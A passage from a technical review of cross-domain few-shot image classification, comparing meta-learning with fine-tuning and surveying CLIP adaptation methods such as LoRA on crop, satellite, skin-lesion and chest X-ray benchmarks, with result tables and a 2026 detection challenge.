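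Comparing methods that use different networks can be misleading, as Luo and colleagues' figures show. A four-layer network with ordinary pretraining scored 65.1% after full fine-tuning, while a ResNet-12 scored 67.0% with a nearest-centroid classifier and no fine-tuning. Those two numbers alone would suggest that fine-tuning lowers the score by about two points. When both methods use the ResNet-12, fine-tuning scores almost eight points higher.

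To separate the two choices, Luo and colleagues adapted each of 25 pretrained networks in up to eight ways. Some networks came from meta-learning, others from ordinary pretraining or from training without labels. The table shows four of these networks and their average 5-way 5-shot accuracy over the nine collections. "Prototypical" means the network was trained on episodes as a Prototypical Network.

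| Training | Nearest-centroid | Logistic regression | TSA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical, miniImageNet, ResNet-12 | 63.7% | 64.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary, miniImageNet, ResNet-12 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| Prototypical, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68.4% | 68.9% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 79.6% | 84.1% | 84.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored highest for 24 of the 25 networks, and on the remaining one it trailed TSA by less than the margin of error. It also raised the scores of networks trained by meta-learning, by about ten points each in the table. How to train the backbone and how to adapt it are therefore separate choices, and the same network can be meta-learned and then fine-tuned.

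Luo and colleagues call training and adaptation "uncorrelated", by which they mean that changing one doesn't alter the ranking of the other. This isn't the statistical sense of the word. Formally, training method $b$ ranks at least as high as $a$ if, for every adaptation method $i$,

$$\text{Avg}(a,i)-\text{CI}(a,i)<\text{Avg}(b,i)+\text{CI}(b,i),$$

where Avg is the average accuracy and CI the half-width of its 95% confidence interval. In other words, $a$ must never be clearly better than $b$. The two choices are uncorrelated if this rule puts all the training methods in one order and all the adaptation methods in another. It is a lenient test, since any two methods with overlapping intervals pass.

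The ranking of networks can depend on how they are adapted. The Prototypical ResNet-50 clearly beats S2M2, an ordinarily pretrained network, after full fine-tuning (78.4% to 76.9%), but clearly trails it when both are adapted with URL, which trains only a linear layer on frozen features (69.7% to 70.9%). A comparison on frozen features can therefore mislead someone who intends to fine-tune. The ranking of adaptation methods holds up well across networks.

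The table also suggests why studies disagree about how to train the backbone. After fine-tuning, the two miniImageNet networks are within a point of each other, with overlapping intervals, while the two ImageNet networks are 6.5 points apart. In a separate experiment with nearest-centroid classification, Luo and colleagues varied the amount of ImageNet data. Training on episodes and ordinary pretraining did about equally well with little data, but ordinary pretraining did better as the data grew, most visibly on aircraft, birds, fungi and flowers. They suspect this is because an ordinary classifier has to tell all the base classes apart at once, whereas an episode contains only a few. A study can therefore find little difference between the two methods if its base dataset is small, and a clear difference if it is large.

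Some meta-learning helps in this grid. FEAT, which adds training on episodes after ordinary pretraining, reached 76.8% with a fine-tuned ResNet-12, about two points above ordinary pretraining alone. IER, a more elaborate method that doesn't use episodes, reached 77.5% with the same type of network.

### Augmented meta-learners against augmented fine-tuning

The most direct challenge to fine-tuning's lead under domain shift came from Wang and Deng (2021), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation*. They wanted meta-learners to train on harder tasks than the base classes provide. Instead of minimising the loss on the source tasks $\mathcal{T}_0$, they aim to minimise it on the worst distribution of tasks within some distance $\rho$:

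$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{D(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{T}_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(T;\theta)\big].$$

Nobody can search all such distributions, so the method approximates the worst case one episode at a time. It starts with the episode's real images and takes five or ten gradient steps that change the pixels to raise the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered images with the original labels. It also passes some episodes through random filters, which change textures but keep shapes.

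*Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (Hu and Ma, 2022) alters the features instead. The method rescales and shifts the features in each layer to resemble features from another domain. It also trains the backbone to make the original and altered features hard to tell apart.

Both pairs of researchers pretrained a ResNet-10 on miniImageNet and tested on eight other collections: birds, cars, places, plants and the four BSCD-FSL targets. For the comparison with fine-tuning, they made 15 altered copies of support images per class and let every method adapt to these as well as to the originals. Besides Matching and Relation Networks, they used a graph neural network (GNN), which passes information between images, and a transductive propagation network (TPN), which spreads labels from support images to similar queries. These are the averages over the eight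 collections:

| Method | Source | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining, fine-tuned | Both | 45.5% | 61.1% |
| Relation Network | Wang and Deng | 45.9% | 61.2% |
| Matching Network | Hu and Ma | 46.2% | 62.0% |
| GNN | Wang and Deng | 47.0% | 64.8% |
| GNN | Hu and Ma | 47.7% | 65.4% |
| TPN | Wang and Deng | 49.9% | 64.0% |
| TPN | Hu and Ma | 49.3% | 63.8% |

All the meta-learners beat the fine-tuned baseline on average, but the Relation Network's lead is negligible and the Matching Network's is at most one point. On skin lesions and plants, the Relation Network scored below the baseline at both shot levels. The two papers' findings also aren't independent. Their fine-tuning scores match to two decimal places in all 16 combinations of collection and shot level, so Hu and Ma almost certainly reused Wang and Deng's.

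These meta-learners relied heavily on fine-tuning, since they started from an ordinarily pretrained backbone and then adapted to each support set by gradient descent. Before this adaptation, Wang and Deng's GNN averaged 43.8% at one shot and 60.9% at five, slightly below the fine-tuned baseline. Their Relation Network averaged 41.2% and 53.6%, well below it. The results suggest that training a pretrained network further on hard episodes can make it a better starting point for fine-tuning, but they don't show that meta-learning can replace fine-tuning under domain shift.

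### Access to the queries

TPN also uses the unlabelled queries. In one-shot tasks, this can add more than TPN's entire lead of four points, as it did on miniImageNet, where it added eight points to fine-tuning. The GNN may benefit in a similar way, since Hu and Ma describe it as exchanging information between labelled and unlabelled data. The Relation and Matching Networks are the only two without an obvious advantage of this kind, and they have the smallest leads in the table.

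Luo and colleagues' MAML models get similar help, because their batch normalisation uses averages over the queries. In one-shot tests after fine-tuning, their MAML ResNet-12 scored lower than the Prototypical one on miniImageNet (58.5% to 60.7%), but slightly higher on the nine other collections (53.7% to 53.1%). They think the query averages may explain why MAML does so much better on unfamiliar collections. If so, researchers who overlooked this detail could report that MAML copes especially well with domain shift.

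### Support-set size and the choice of benchmark

Larger support sets and test tasks further from the pretraining data both favour full fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues found both effects with the ordinary miniImageNet ResNet-12. With 25 labelled images, fine-tuning beat the nearest-centroid classifier by 0.9 points on miniImageNet's novel classes and by 7.9 on the nine other datasets. With five images, one per class, its lead was 0.5 and 3.3 points.

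Differences between benchmarks help explain why researchers came to prefer different methods. The best methods on miniImageNet mostly leave the backbone unchanged, because updating it on 5 or 25 images similar to the pretraining data brings little gain. Methods that adapt the backbone became popular on Meta-Dataset and BSCD-FSL, where support sets are often much larger and the images less like the pretraining data. Dumoulin and colleagues (2021) combined Meta-Dataset with VTAB, a transfer-learning benchmark, to connect few-shot classification with the wider study of visual features. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting results at several specified ways and shots, on datasets at varying distances from the pretraining data.

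### Noise between episodes

A difference of a point or two can also come from the draw of episodes. If two methods score $A$ and $B$ on an episode, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

When both methods run on the same episodes, the covariance between their scores is usually positive, because an episode with odd support images tends to be hard for both. The difference between their scores is then less noisy than it would be if each method ran on separately drawn episodes.

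Lafargue and colleagues tested every method on the same 600 tasks, which made small differences between methods easier to detect. On one-shot fungi tasks, their baseline scored 53.0%, with an interval of ±0.9 points. Fine-tuning the backbone on related base classes raised the score by 1.1 points, with an interval of ±0.4 for the paired difference. Using a separate draw of 600 tasks for each method would have widened that interval to about ±1.3, which is larger than the gain.

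Pairing helps less when the methods fail on different episodes. For fine-tuning on the support set, the paired interval on one-shot birds was still ±0.9, but the loss was 19 points. Noise between episodes can't explain why Lafargue and colleagues disagree so widely with Luo and colleagues.

These intervals also leave out how much a network's score would change if it were retrained from a different random start, because they only describe how much the score of one trained network would change with other episodes. Another training run could therefore reverse a ranking even when 2,000 episodes give a narrow interval.

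### Why MAML can lead on familiar tasks

Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, investigated why the ranking changes with the test tasks. They compared MAML and Reptile with a version of fine-tuning that trains only a new head. Their explanation starts with what each method optimises. Ordinary pretraining lowers the network's loss before any adaptation. Reptile lowers the loss throughout adaptation, while MAML lowers only the loss at the end, so MAML's starting weights can perform poorly before adaptation.

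A toy problem with a single parameter $x$ shows how ordinary training and MAML can differ. The first task has loss $1.3(x-5)^2$, which is lowest at 5. The second has loss $(x-100)^2$ above 50, with its minimum at 100, and $-5x+2750$ below 50. At $x=30$, the gradient is 65 for the first task and −5 for the second, so ordinary training on both moves towards 5 and gets stuck there. With 25 steps per task, MAML settled near 85, from which gradient descent can reach either minimum.

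In tests on images, Huisman and colleagues found that MAML's advantage over fine-tuning on familiar tasks depends on keeping its trained output layer and on training with few examples per class. MAML and Reptile keep their trained output layer for each new task, whereas the fine-tuned network gets a random one. The meta-learners became less accurate when they were given a random output layer too, and extra gradient steps didn't make up the difference. MAML also did worse on one-shot test tasks the more examples per class it saw in its training tasks. Training with few examples seems to give it starting weights that resist overfitting to a single example, which helps as long as the test tasks resemble the training tasks.

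To compare the features themselves, they froze each backbone and trained a new head on 60% of the test images to separate all the test classes at once. The ordinarily pretrained backbone was the most accurate on the remaining 40% in every case. Their view that ordinary pretraining produces more varied features is based on this result.

The link between better features and better few-shot accuracy is less consistent. For fine-tuned networks moved from miniImageNet to birds, the correlation between the two was 0.71. For MAML, it was −0.85 on the same transfer and 0.90 in the reverse direction. These figures come from only three backbone types, and Huisman and colleagues advise great caution in interpreting them. Still, the figures cast doubt on the idea that feature quality alone determines how well MAML transfers.

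By this account, meta-learning should do better than fine-tuning when the backbone is shallow and the test tasks resemble the training tasks, and it should lose that advantage as the backbone gets deeper or the tasks become less similar. This fits the results on everyday photographs and birds, but not those on handwritten characters, where the meta-learners did better than fine-tuning after a change of dataset.

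### Earthquakes, and whether diversity helps

Myren and colleagues found another exception in earthquake recordings. Their collection, SeisTask, has 243 tasks, one for each combination of five simulator settings with three levels each. In every task, the network must classify five-second recordings as containing an earthquake signal or only noise, and the noise is five times as powerful as the signal. They grouped the tasks by how similarly networks represented them and held out a branch of 102 for testing. As a harder test, they used 35 tasks made from real earthquakes.

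FOMAML (a simplified MAML) and Reptile matched or beat ordinary pretraining in nearly every test on the real earthquakes, where the shift was greatest. On the simulated test tasks, the winner depended on the size of the network and the amount of data. This is nearly the opposite of Huisman and colleagues' account, in which the meta-learners should do best on the familiar tasks.

Two features of the experiment may explain the conflict. The networks were tiny, with 389 to about 274,000 weights. The classes also never changed, because every task was to detect whether a signal was present, so each method could keep the output layer it had already trained. That makes the problem closer to domain adaptation than to learning new classes.

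If anything, the scoring favoured ordinary pretraining. Myren and colleagues used each method's best accuracy on the evaluation data over 20 fine-tuning steps. The ordinary network sometimes overfitted and got worse after its peak, and a real user wouldn't know when to stop. They also trained networks from scratch on each test task, using up to 150 examples per class. With that much data, training from scratch beat both kinds of pretraining on the real earthquakes.

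Myren and colleagues then tested whether meta-learning works better when the training tasks are more varied. Miranda and colleagues had proposed that task diversity explains why MAML wins on some image benchmarks and ordinary pretraining wins on others, though their own results fitted that explanation only loosely. Myren and colleagues trained the meta-learners either on tasks drawn with equal probability or on a more varied selection, which drew less often from large groups of similar tasks. The varied selection lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks and raised it on the real earthquakes. In both cases, accuracy was higher when the training tasks were more like the test tasks. Variety in itself didn't help, which may be why a benchmark's diversity score predicts the better method so poorly.

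### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Wang and Deng call their comparison with fine-tuning fair because every method uses the same amount of data from the target domain. They also gave every method the same ResNet-10, miniImageNet base classes, initial pretraining and altered copies of the support images. Under these conditions, their GNN beat the fine-tuned baseline by 3.8 points at five shots.

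It isn't yet clear that episodic training produced those 3.8 points. The GNN had an extra stage of training on adversarially altered images that the baseline didn't have. The GNN also adapted with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, while the baseline used stochastic gradient descent at 0.01. Given the dispute over learning rates, the difference in optimiser and learning rate is enough on its own to leave the result uncertain.

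A fairer test would give the baseline an equally long extra stage of ordinary classification training on images altered to raise its own loss. Every method would have the same budget and validation data for choosing learning rates, and the baseline would have separate rates for its backbone and head. Either every method would use the unlabelled queries, including through batch normalisation, or none would. The researchers would test all the methods on the same episodes and repeat the training from several random starts. If the GNN still led by almost four points, the remaining explanations would be its episodic training and its way of comparing images. Training the same GNN without episodes, where its design allows, would help separate the two.

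## Do larger pretrained models remove the problem?

Broader pretraining has nearly solved some tasks that are far from the pretraining data, but has barely improved accuracy on others. One of the best recent methods uses CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, it correctly classifies about 97% of crop images and 94% of satellite images, but only 27% of chest X-rays. In 2020, a small fully fine-tuned network pretrained on miniImageNet scored 89%, 79% and 26% respectively.

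### What broader pretraining added

Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much outside data contributes in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*. They took a network pretrained on such data, trained it further on episodes as a Prototypical Network, and then fine-tuned the whole backbone on each task. Most of their experiments used DINO, which trains a network on unlabeled ImageNet photographs to give consistent outputs for a large crop and several small crops of the same photograph. CLIP instead trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its caption get similar features.

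The next table leaves out the fine-tuning stage. It gives average accuracy on Meta-Dataset and 5-way 5-shot accuracy on the other two collections.

| Network | Pretraining | Episodes | Meta-Dataset | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | Yes | 63.3% | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| Small vision transformer | None | Yes | 52.8% | 49.1% | 59.8% |
| Small vision transformer | DINO | No | 67.4% | 97.0% | 79.8% |
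| Small vision transformer | DINO | Yes | 78.4% | 98.0% | 92.5% |
| Larger vision transformer | CLIP | Yes | 80.0% | 98.1% | 93.2% |

The transformer did worse than a ResNet-18 without pretraining, and pretraining doubled its accuracy on miniImageNet. Training on episodes then added only one point on miniImageNet but 11 on Meta-Dataset and 13 on CIFAR-FS, so meta-learning was still useful after better pretraining. Better pretraining may change which meta-learner is best. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS with DINO features, MetaOptNet scored 70.2%, slightly lower than with its original ResNet-12, while the simpler Prototypical Network reached 81.1%.

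DINO's pretraining photographs include miniImageNet's novel classes, though without labels, so the scores no longer strictly measure performance on unseen classes. Hu and colleagues argue that such overlap is almost unavoidable, and that it matters when testing a meta-learning algorithm but not when someone just wants a good classifier from a few labeled examples.

Fine-tuning still helped on unfamiliar collections. After training on episodes from eight of Meta-Dataset's collections, the small transformer averaged 55.7% on the two others, traffic signs and common objects. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 raised this to 73.3% but lowered the average over all ten collections from 78.4% to 76.1%. Choosing a rate for each collection, using five extra labelled tasks from it, raised the averages to 75.7% on the two unfamiliar collections and 83.1% over all ten. The candidate rates included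 zero, meaning no fine-tuning.

On the two medical targets of BSCD-FSL, the full pipeline with DINO scored 50.1% on skin lesions and 27.3% on X-rays with five examples per class, at most two points above the fine-tuned ResNet-10 of 2020. With 50 examples per class, it scored 73.5% and 41.4%, six to seven points above the ResNet-10. The stronger features therefore helped more when there were enough labels to use them.

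### How can anyone tell whether a task is new to the model?

Researchers can read the list of 64 base classes for a network pretrained on miniImageNet, but they can't check a web-scale collection of captioned images this way. In *Intervene or Trust CLIP?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test the model instead of its training data.

CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples. Its text encoder turns the name or description of each class $k$ into a feature vector $t_k$, and an image gets the class whose vector is closest in angle to its own features $f(x)$. The test is how often this works on the support set $S$ before any training:

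$$c=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_k\cos(f(x),t_k)=y\big].$$

On 5-way 1-shot tasks, where guessing gives 20%, $c$ averages 62% on both crops and satellite images, 30% on skin lesions and 21% on chest X-rays. In five other datasets, $c$ is between 75% and 82% on textures, aircraft and plants photographed in the field, but only 24% on endoscopy images and 21% on retinal images.

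A low score doesn't prove that the images are unfamiliar, because the score also depends on how the class descriptions are worded. In *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, Liu, Deng and Shao (2026) classified 40.9% of crop images correctly using the template "a photo of a" plus the class name. With a fixed visual description of each disease instead, the same network classified 61.9% of the same images correctly.

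CLIP's image features can also be useful when its text features classify poorly. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy is close to chance on both endoscopy and retinal images. After fine-tuning, Liu, Zhu and colleagues got 71.8% on endoscopy images and 41.1% on retinal images, averaged over one and five shots. So $c$ measures how well the text features classify images without fine-tuning, and only roughly predicts how well fine-tuning on a few labelled examples will work.

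### Low-rank adaptation

Most of the recent work on CLIP and distant domains assumes that the user has the pretrained model but not its training data. The usual way to fine-tune it is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+AB.$$

If $W$ is 768 by 768, as in the image encoder of the CLIP model that these studies mostly use, it has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 16, $A$ is 768 by 16 and $B$ is 16 by 768, so together they have 24,576 weights, about 4% as many. One of the two starts at zero, which makes $AB$ zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. After training, the user can add $AB$ to $W$, so the network runs as fast as before.

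Training minimises cross-entropy on the support set, using a cosine head with the text features $t_k$ as its weight vectors and a fixed scale of 100. Like an imprinted head, this head contains some information about each class before training starts, but the information comes from words rather than from a single photograph that may be atypical.

*Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with prompt tuning, which trains extra input tokens and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Prompt tuning usually does better on familiar kinds of image, but on the four BSCD-FSL targets, LoRA averaged 66.0% accuracy at five shots, compared with 62.8% for MaPLe, the best prompt method.

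### Attention collapse

Zhao and colleagues' explanation concerns the class token, which a vision transformer processes alongside the image patches and whose final vector represents the whole image. Like the patches, it attends to every token, including itself. On distant domains, they found that most of the attention weight goes to the class token itself, so little information from the patches reaches the final features. They call this attention collapse. LoRA can correct it because it changes the matrices that compute the attention weights. Prompt tuning doesn't change those matrices, and in their plots the attention weights hardly changed.

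The evidence that collapse explains the gap between LoRA and MaPLe is mixed. The measure of how widely attention spreads averages 11.15 for LoRA and 11.07 for MaPLe, a very small difference, and on X-rays MaPLe has the higher value. In another experiment, adding noise to the last two attention layers concentrated the attention and made the classes harder to separate. But noise also destroys information, so this doesn't show that the collapse found in practice causes errors.

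Their remedy, Semantic Probe, borrows attention from the text side. The final token of the text encoder, compared with the image patches, tends to pick out the relevant regions better than the class token does. The method mixes the two sets of weights:

$$a'=0.8\,a_{\text{class}}+0.2\,[0;\,a_{\text{text}}].$$

If the class token gave 60% of its weight to itself and 40% to the patches, it now gives 48% and 52%. A second component adds a loss term that pulls image and text features together.

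In a control experiment that used LoRA and the same class descriptions throughout, average 5-shot accuracy was 67.1% without any correction, 67.7% with the text token's weights, and 65.5% with uniform weights in their place. Spreading attention therefore helped only when it went to the right patches, and even then the gain was 0.6 points.

The full method raised LoRA from 66.0% to 68.0%, but 1.1 of those two points came from adding written descriptions of the classes. With the descriptions included, the attention correction and the new loss added 0.9 points to LoRA and 2.5 to MaPLe. The larger gain for MaPLe fits the idea that collapsed attention harms prompt tuning more.

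### The lost text layers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, found that CLIP sometimes did better on distant domains after they removed a middle layer of its text encoder. If the layer were simply harmful, giving it more influence should lower accuracy, so they tested this by mixing 20% of its output into the final text features. Average 1-shot accuracy was 56.0% with ordinary LoRA, 56.3% with the layer removed and 56.7% with the layer emphasised. They conclude that the layer contains useful information that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use.

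These differences are small, and the researchers picked the best layer separately for each target, which a real user couldn't do without extra labelled data. Picking the best of several layers after seeing the results would produce some gain by chance alone. Removing the wrong layer lowered the score by more than five points.

Their test of the cause is more convincing. They compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the same classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The full text encoder was best on the photographs, but removing the seventh layer helped on the renditions. The class names were identical, so the change in the images must be responsible.

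Their remedy, VtT, passes combined image and text features through the text encoder during fine-tuning and trains the image encoder to match the output. It discards the added modules after fine-tuning. Average 1-shot accuracy rose to 58.2%, higher than either removing or emphasising a layer achieved.

The image encoder can have a similar problem. *Selective, Regularized, and Calibrated* (Ma, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies few-shot segmentation, where a model marks which pixels belong to an object. The most useful layer of DINOv3, a newer DINO model, changed from task to task, so the method chooses a layer for each task by holding out each support image in turn. It fine-tunes less than 2.7% of the parameters.

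### When class names help

Liu, Deng and Shao ran LoRA twice on every episode, once with plain class names and once with detailed descriptions, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how many points the descriptions added.

| Target | Before fine-tuning, 1-shot test | After LoRA, 1-shot | After LoRA, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | +21.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| Satellite | +8.1 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
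| Skin lesions | −0.7 | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| X-rays | −0.8 | +0.4 | +1.5 |

On crops and satellite images, a few labelled examples mostly replaced the benefit of detailed descriptions. LoRA with plain class names correctly classified 84% to 97% of the queries that had been classified correctly only with the detailed text before fine-tuning. On skin lesions, the descriptions helped only after the image features had changed. Anyone choosing a description by its accuracy before fine-tuning would have rejected the better one.

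Liu, Deng and Shao also gave each class the description of a different class. This lowered accuracy on crops, satellite images and skin lesions, so the gains there come from the meaning of the text, not just its length. On X-rays, accuracy after LoRA did not differ significantly between right and wrong descriptions. The descriptions drew on a separate pool of reference images from the target domains, so they contain information that a user with only five photographs might not have.

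### Should every target get the same remedy?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested two earlier methods, ATHA and TIR, which adjust the features of image patches in the same way on every target. On 1-shot crops, both did worse than plain LoRA. The researchers explain this with a simple model. Let the weight vector for class $k$ be a mixture of the support average $\hat\mu_k$ and the unadapted text features $t_k$, with a share $\gamma$ for the text. If the support average has expected squared error $v$ and the text features are a distance $\delta$ from the true class average, the expected squared error of the mixture is

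$$R(\gamma)=(1-\gamma)^2v+\gamma^2\delta^2.$$

This is lowest at $\gamma=v/(v+\delta^2)$. If $\delta^2$ equals $v$ with one example per class, the best share for the text is a half. With five examples, $v$ falls to a fifth of its earlier value, and the best share is one sixth. The original text features should count for more when examples are scarce, and for less when they describe the classes badly.

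Their method, CoGA, applies this by measuring $c$. If $c$ is below 50% and the wrong classes outscore the right one on average, CoGA adjusts the patch features and doubles the learning rate. Otherwise, it averages the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original CLIP's. Across 800 1-shot episodes, the first option was 0.7 points better than the second when $c$ was below 50% and 1.3 points worse when it was above 50%.

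The rule seems to help by distinguishing between domains rather than between individual episodes. On the four targets, CoGA scored 59.56% at one shot, while choosing at random at the same rate within each domain scored 59.48%. A user who knows the images are X-rays could make the same choice by hand. Much of CoGA's gain over plain LoRA comes from its other components, especially the class descriptions, which added 1.7 of the 3.6 points at one shot.

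The table gives 5-way accuracy in percent with LoRA alone, then with each remedy. The LoRA-only figures differ slightly because each group ran its own baseline.

| Remedy | Crops | Satellite | Skin | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, 1-shot | 82.5 → 85.4 | 82.2 → 84.4 | 35.4 → 39.3 | 21.5 → 21.9 |
| Semantic Probe, 1-shot | 85.0 → 85.1 | 80.3 → 82.9 | 34.5 → 38.8 | 21.7 → 23.7 |
| VtT, 1-shot | 84.2 → 87.0 | 81.7 → 85.0 | 36.4 → 38.2 | 21.9 → 22.7 |
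| ATHA, 1-shot | 85.3 → 81.7 | 81.4 → 81.6 | 35.2 → 37.0 | 21.7 → 21.8 |
| TIR, 1-shot | 85.3 → 83.8 | 81.4 → 82.3 | 35.2 → 39.2 | 21.7 → 21.7 |
| CoGA, 1-shot | 85.3 → 87.8 | 81.4 → 85.3 | 35.2 → 42.5 | 21.7 → 22.7 |
| Descriptions, 5-shot | 94.8 → 95.5 | 92.7 → 93.6 | 50.6 → 53.7 | 23.1 → 24.6 |
| Semantic Probe, 5-shot | 96.2 → 96.9 | 92.6 → 93.4 | 50.7 → 56.0 | 24.4 → 25.8 |
| VtT, 5-shot | 95.9 → 97.2 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 52.2 → 56.2 | 24.6 → 26.4 |
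| ATHA, 5-shot | 96.2 → 96.4 | 92.5 → 92.7 | 51.1 → 54.2 | 24.1 → 25.1 |
| TIR, 5-shot | 96.2 → 97.1 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 51.1 → 55.6 | 24.1 → 25.1 |
| CoGA, 5-shot | 96.2 → 97.4 | 92.5 → 93.6 | 51.1 → 58.0 | 24.1 → 26.9 |

Skin lesions gain most at five shots, by three to seven points. No remedy brings X-rays more than seven points above guessing.

### Evidence from object detection

An object detector has to draw a box around each object and name it. *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (Qiu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on three targets: underwater life, cars in car parks, and damage to cars. Teams in the main track could use any pretrained model.

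The score is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object's box by enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the confidence a box needs to count raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

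$$\text{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

where $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$. mAP is the mean over all classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Many benchmarks also average over several overlap thresholds.

The ninth-placed team, QiFans, used Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt. Without fine-tuning, it scored 57.06 on cars with the prompt "car" but only 9.12 on car damage. The team then fine-tuned it on 60 images of damage, ten for each of six types. They froze the text encoder and used a learning rate five times higher for the head than for the backbone. This raised the damage score to 33.78, and accepting less confident boxes raised it to 36.08. They did not fine-tune for the car and underwater targets. Richer prompts raised the underwater score from 11.23 to 23.42, but adding synonyms for "car" lowered the car score by 16 points.

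The table gives mAP with one example per class, then with ten.

| Entry | Underwater | Cars | Car damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDUROILab_Lenovo, 1st | 57.0 → 58.1 | 59.2 → 59.2 | 45.2 → 48.8 |
| CDiscover, 2nd | 34.6 → 42.1 | 63.3 → 61.3 | 39.7 → 48.3 |
| NJUST-KMG, 3rd | 35.6 → 46.2 | 60.4 → 61.1 | 40.1 → 44.5 |
| Manifold, 8th | 29.3 → 33.4 | 58.3 → 58.3 | 21.8 → 40.6 |
| QiFans, 9th | 23.4 → 23.4 | 57.1 → 57.1 | 36.1 → 36.1 |

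QiFans has the same damage score in both columns, apparently because the team used the model trained on ten examples per class throughout, so its 36.1 isn't a true one-shot result.

The winners did not fine-tune on cars either, and no team gained much by doing so. The highest score there, 63.6, is less than seven points above what QiFans got from a one-word prompt. Skipping fine-tuning was probably a mistake on the underwater images. Manifold used the same type of detector, fine-tuned it on the support images plus copies with generated backgrounds, and scored ten points higher with ten examples per class. The winners had a much larger lead, partly because they used Qwen3-VL, a large model that handles images and text, to correct class names after finding that their detector located most objects but often named them wrongly.

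Broad pretraining helped overall. In a separate track, where teams could train only on the COCO collection of everyday photographs, the best overall score was 134, compared with 217 in the main track. But on car damage with ten examples per class, the best COCO-only team scored 36.3, level with QiFans. Qiu and colleagues also report that without fine-tuning, SAM3, another broadly pretrained model, scored over 50 on cars but under 10 on damage. Two models failed on the same target, which suggests that their pretraining data have the same gap, or that scratches and dents are hard for any model to box because they lack clear edges.

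### Are X-rays still the hardest target?

In 2020, crops were the easiest target, followed by satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays. That order still holds for every fine-tuned CLIP model in the 5-shot rows above, but the order of crops and satellite images is less consistent in other settings. Before fine-tuning and with plain class names, CLIP does better on satellite images (54.9%) than on crops (40.9%), and at one shot the two are sometimes level.

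The gaps in error rate between targets have changed much more than their order of difficulty. From the fully fine-tuned ResNet-10 of 2020 to CoGA, the 5-shot error rate fell from 10.7% to 2.6% on crops and from 20.9% to 6.4% on satellite images. It fell from 51.9% to 42.0% on skin lesions, and only from 74.0% to 73.1% on X-rays.

Newer backbones don't change this. With PE-Core, a more recent image-and-text model, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reached 60.0% on skin lesions and 27.1% on X-rays at five shots. In the comparison by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, the highest 5-shot X-ray score is 28.9%, from a ResNet-10 adapted with a method called IM-DCL. Liu, Deng and Shao caution that published methods differ in their access to target images and in other ways, so a lead of a point or two means little. Still, a small network can evidently score about as well as CLIP on X-rays.

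Image size may be part of the reason. The CLIP experiments by Liu, Deng and Shao used images of 224 by 224 pixels, which could blur small signs of disease. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) links DINOv3's performance to image resolution, but it used 816,183 chest X-rays, with far more labels than a few-shot task has.

The order also depends on what the model has to do with the image. For segmentation, Ma and colleagues list results for PANet, an older network trained on everyday photographs. Its masks overlap the true ones by 57.8% on chest X-rays and 25.3% on skin lesions with one labelled example, and by 69.3% and 34.0% with five. PANet can therefore outline structures in a chest X-ray after one example, which fits Oh and colleagues' finding that classifying X-rays is hard in itself. On skin lesions, *Exploiting DINOv3-Based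 Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that a method based on the newer DINOv3 features did slightly worse at outlining than two older ways of pretraining without labels.
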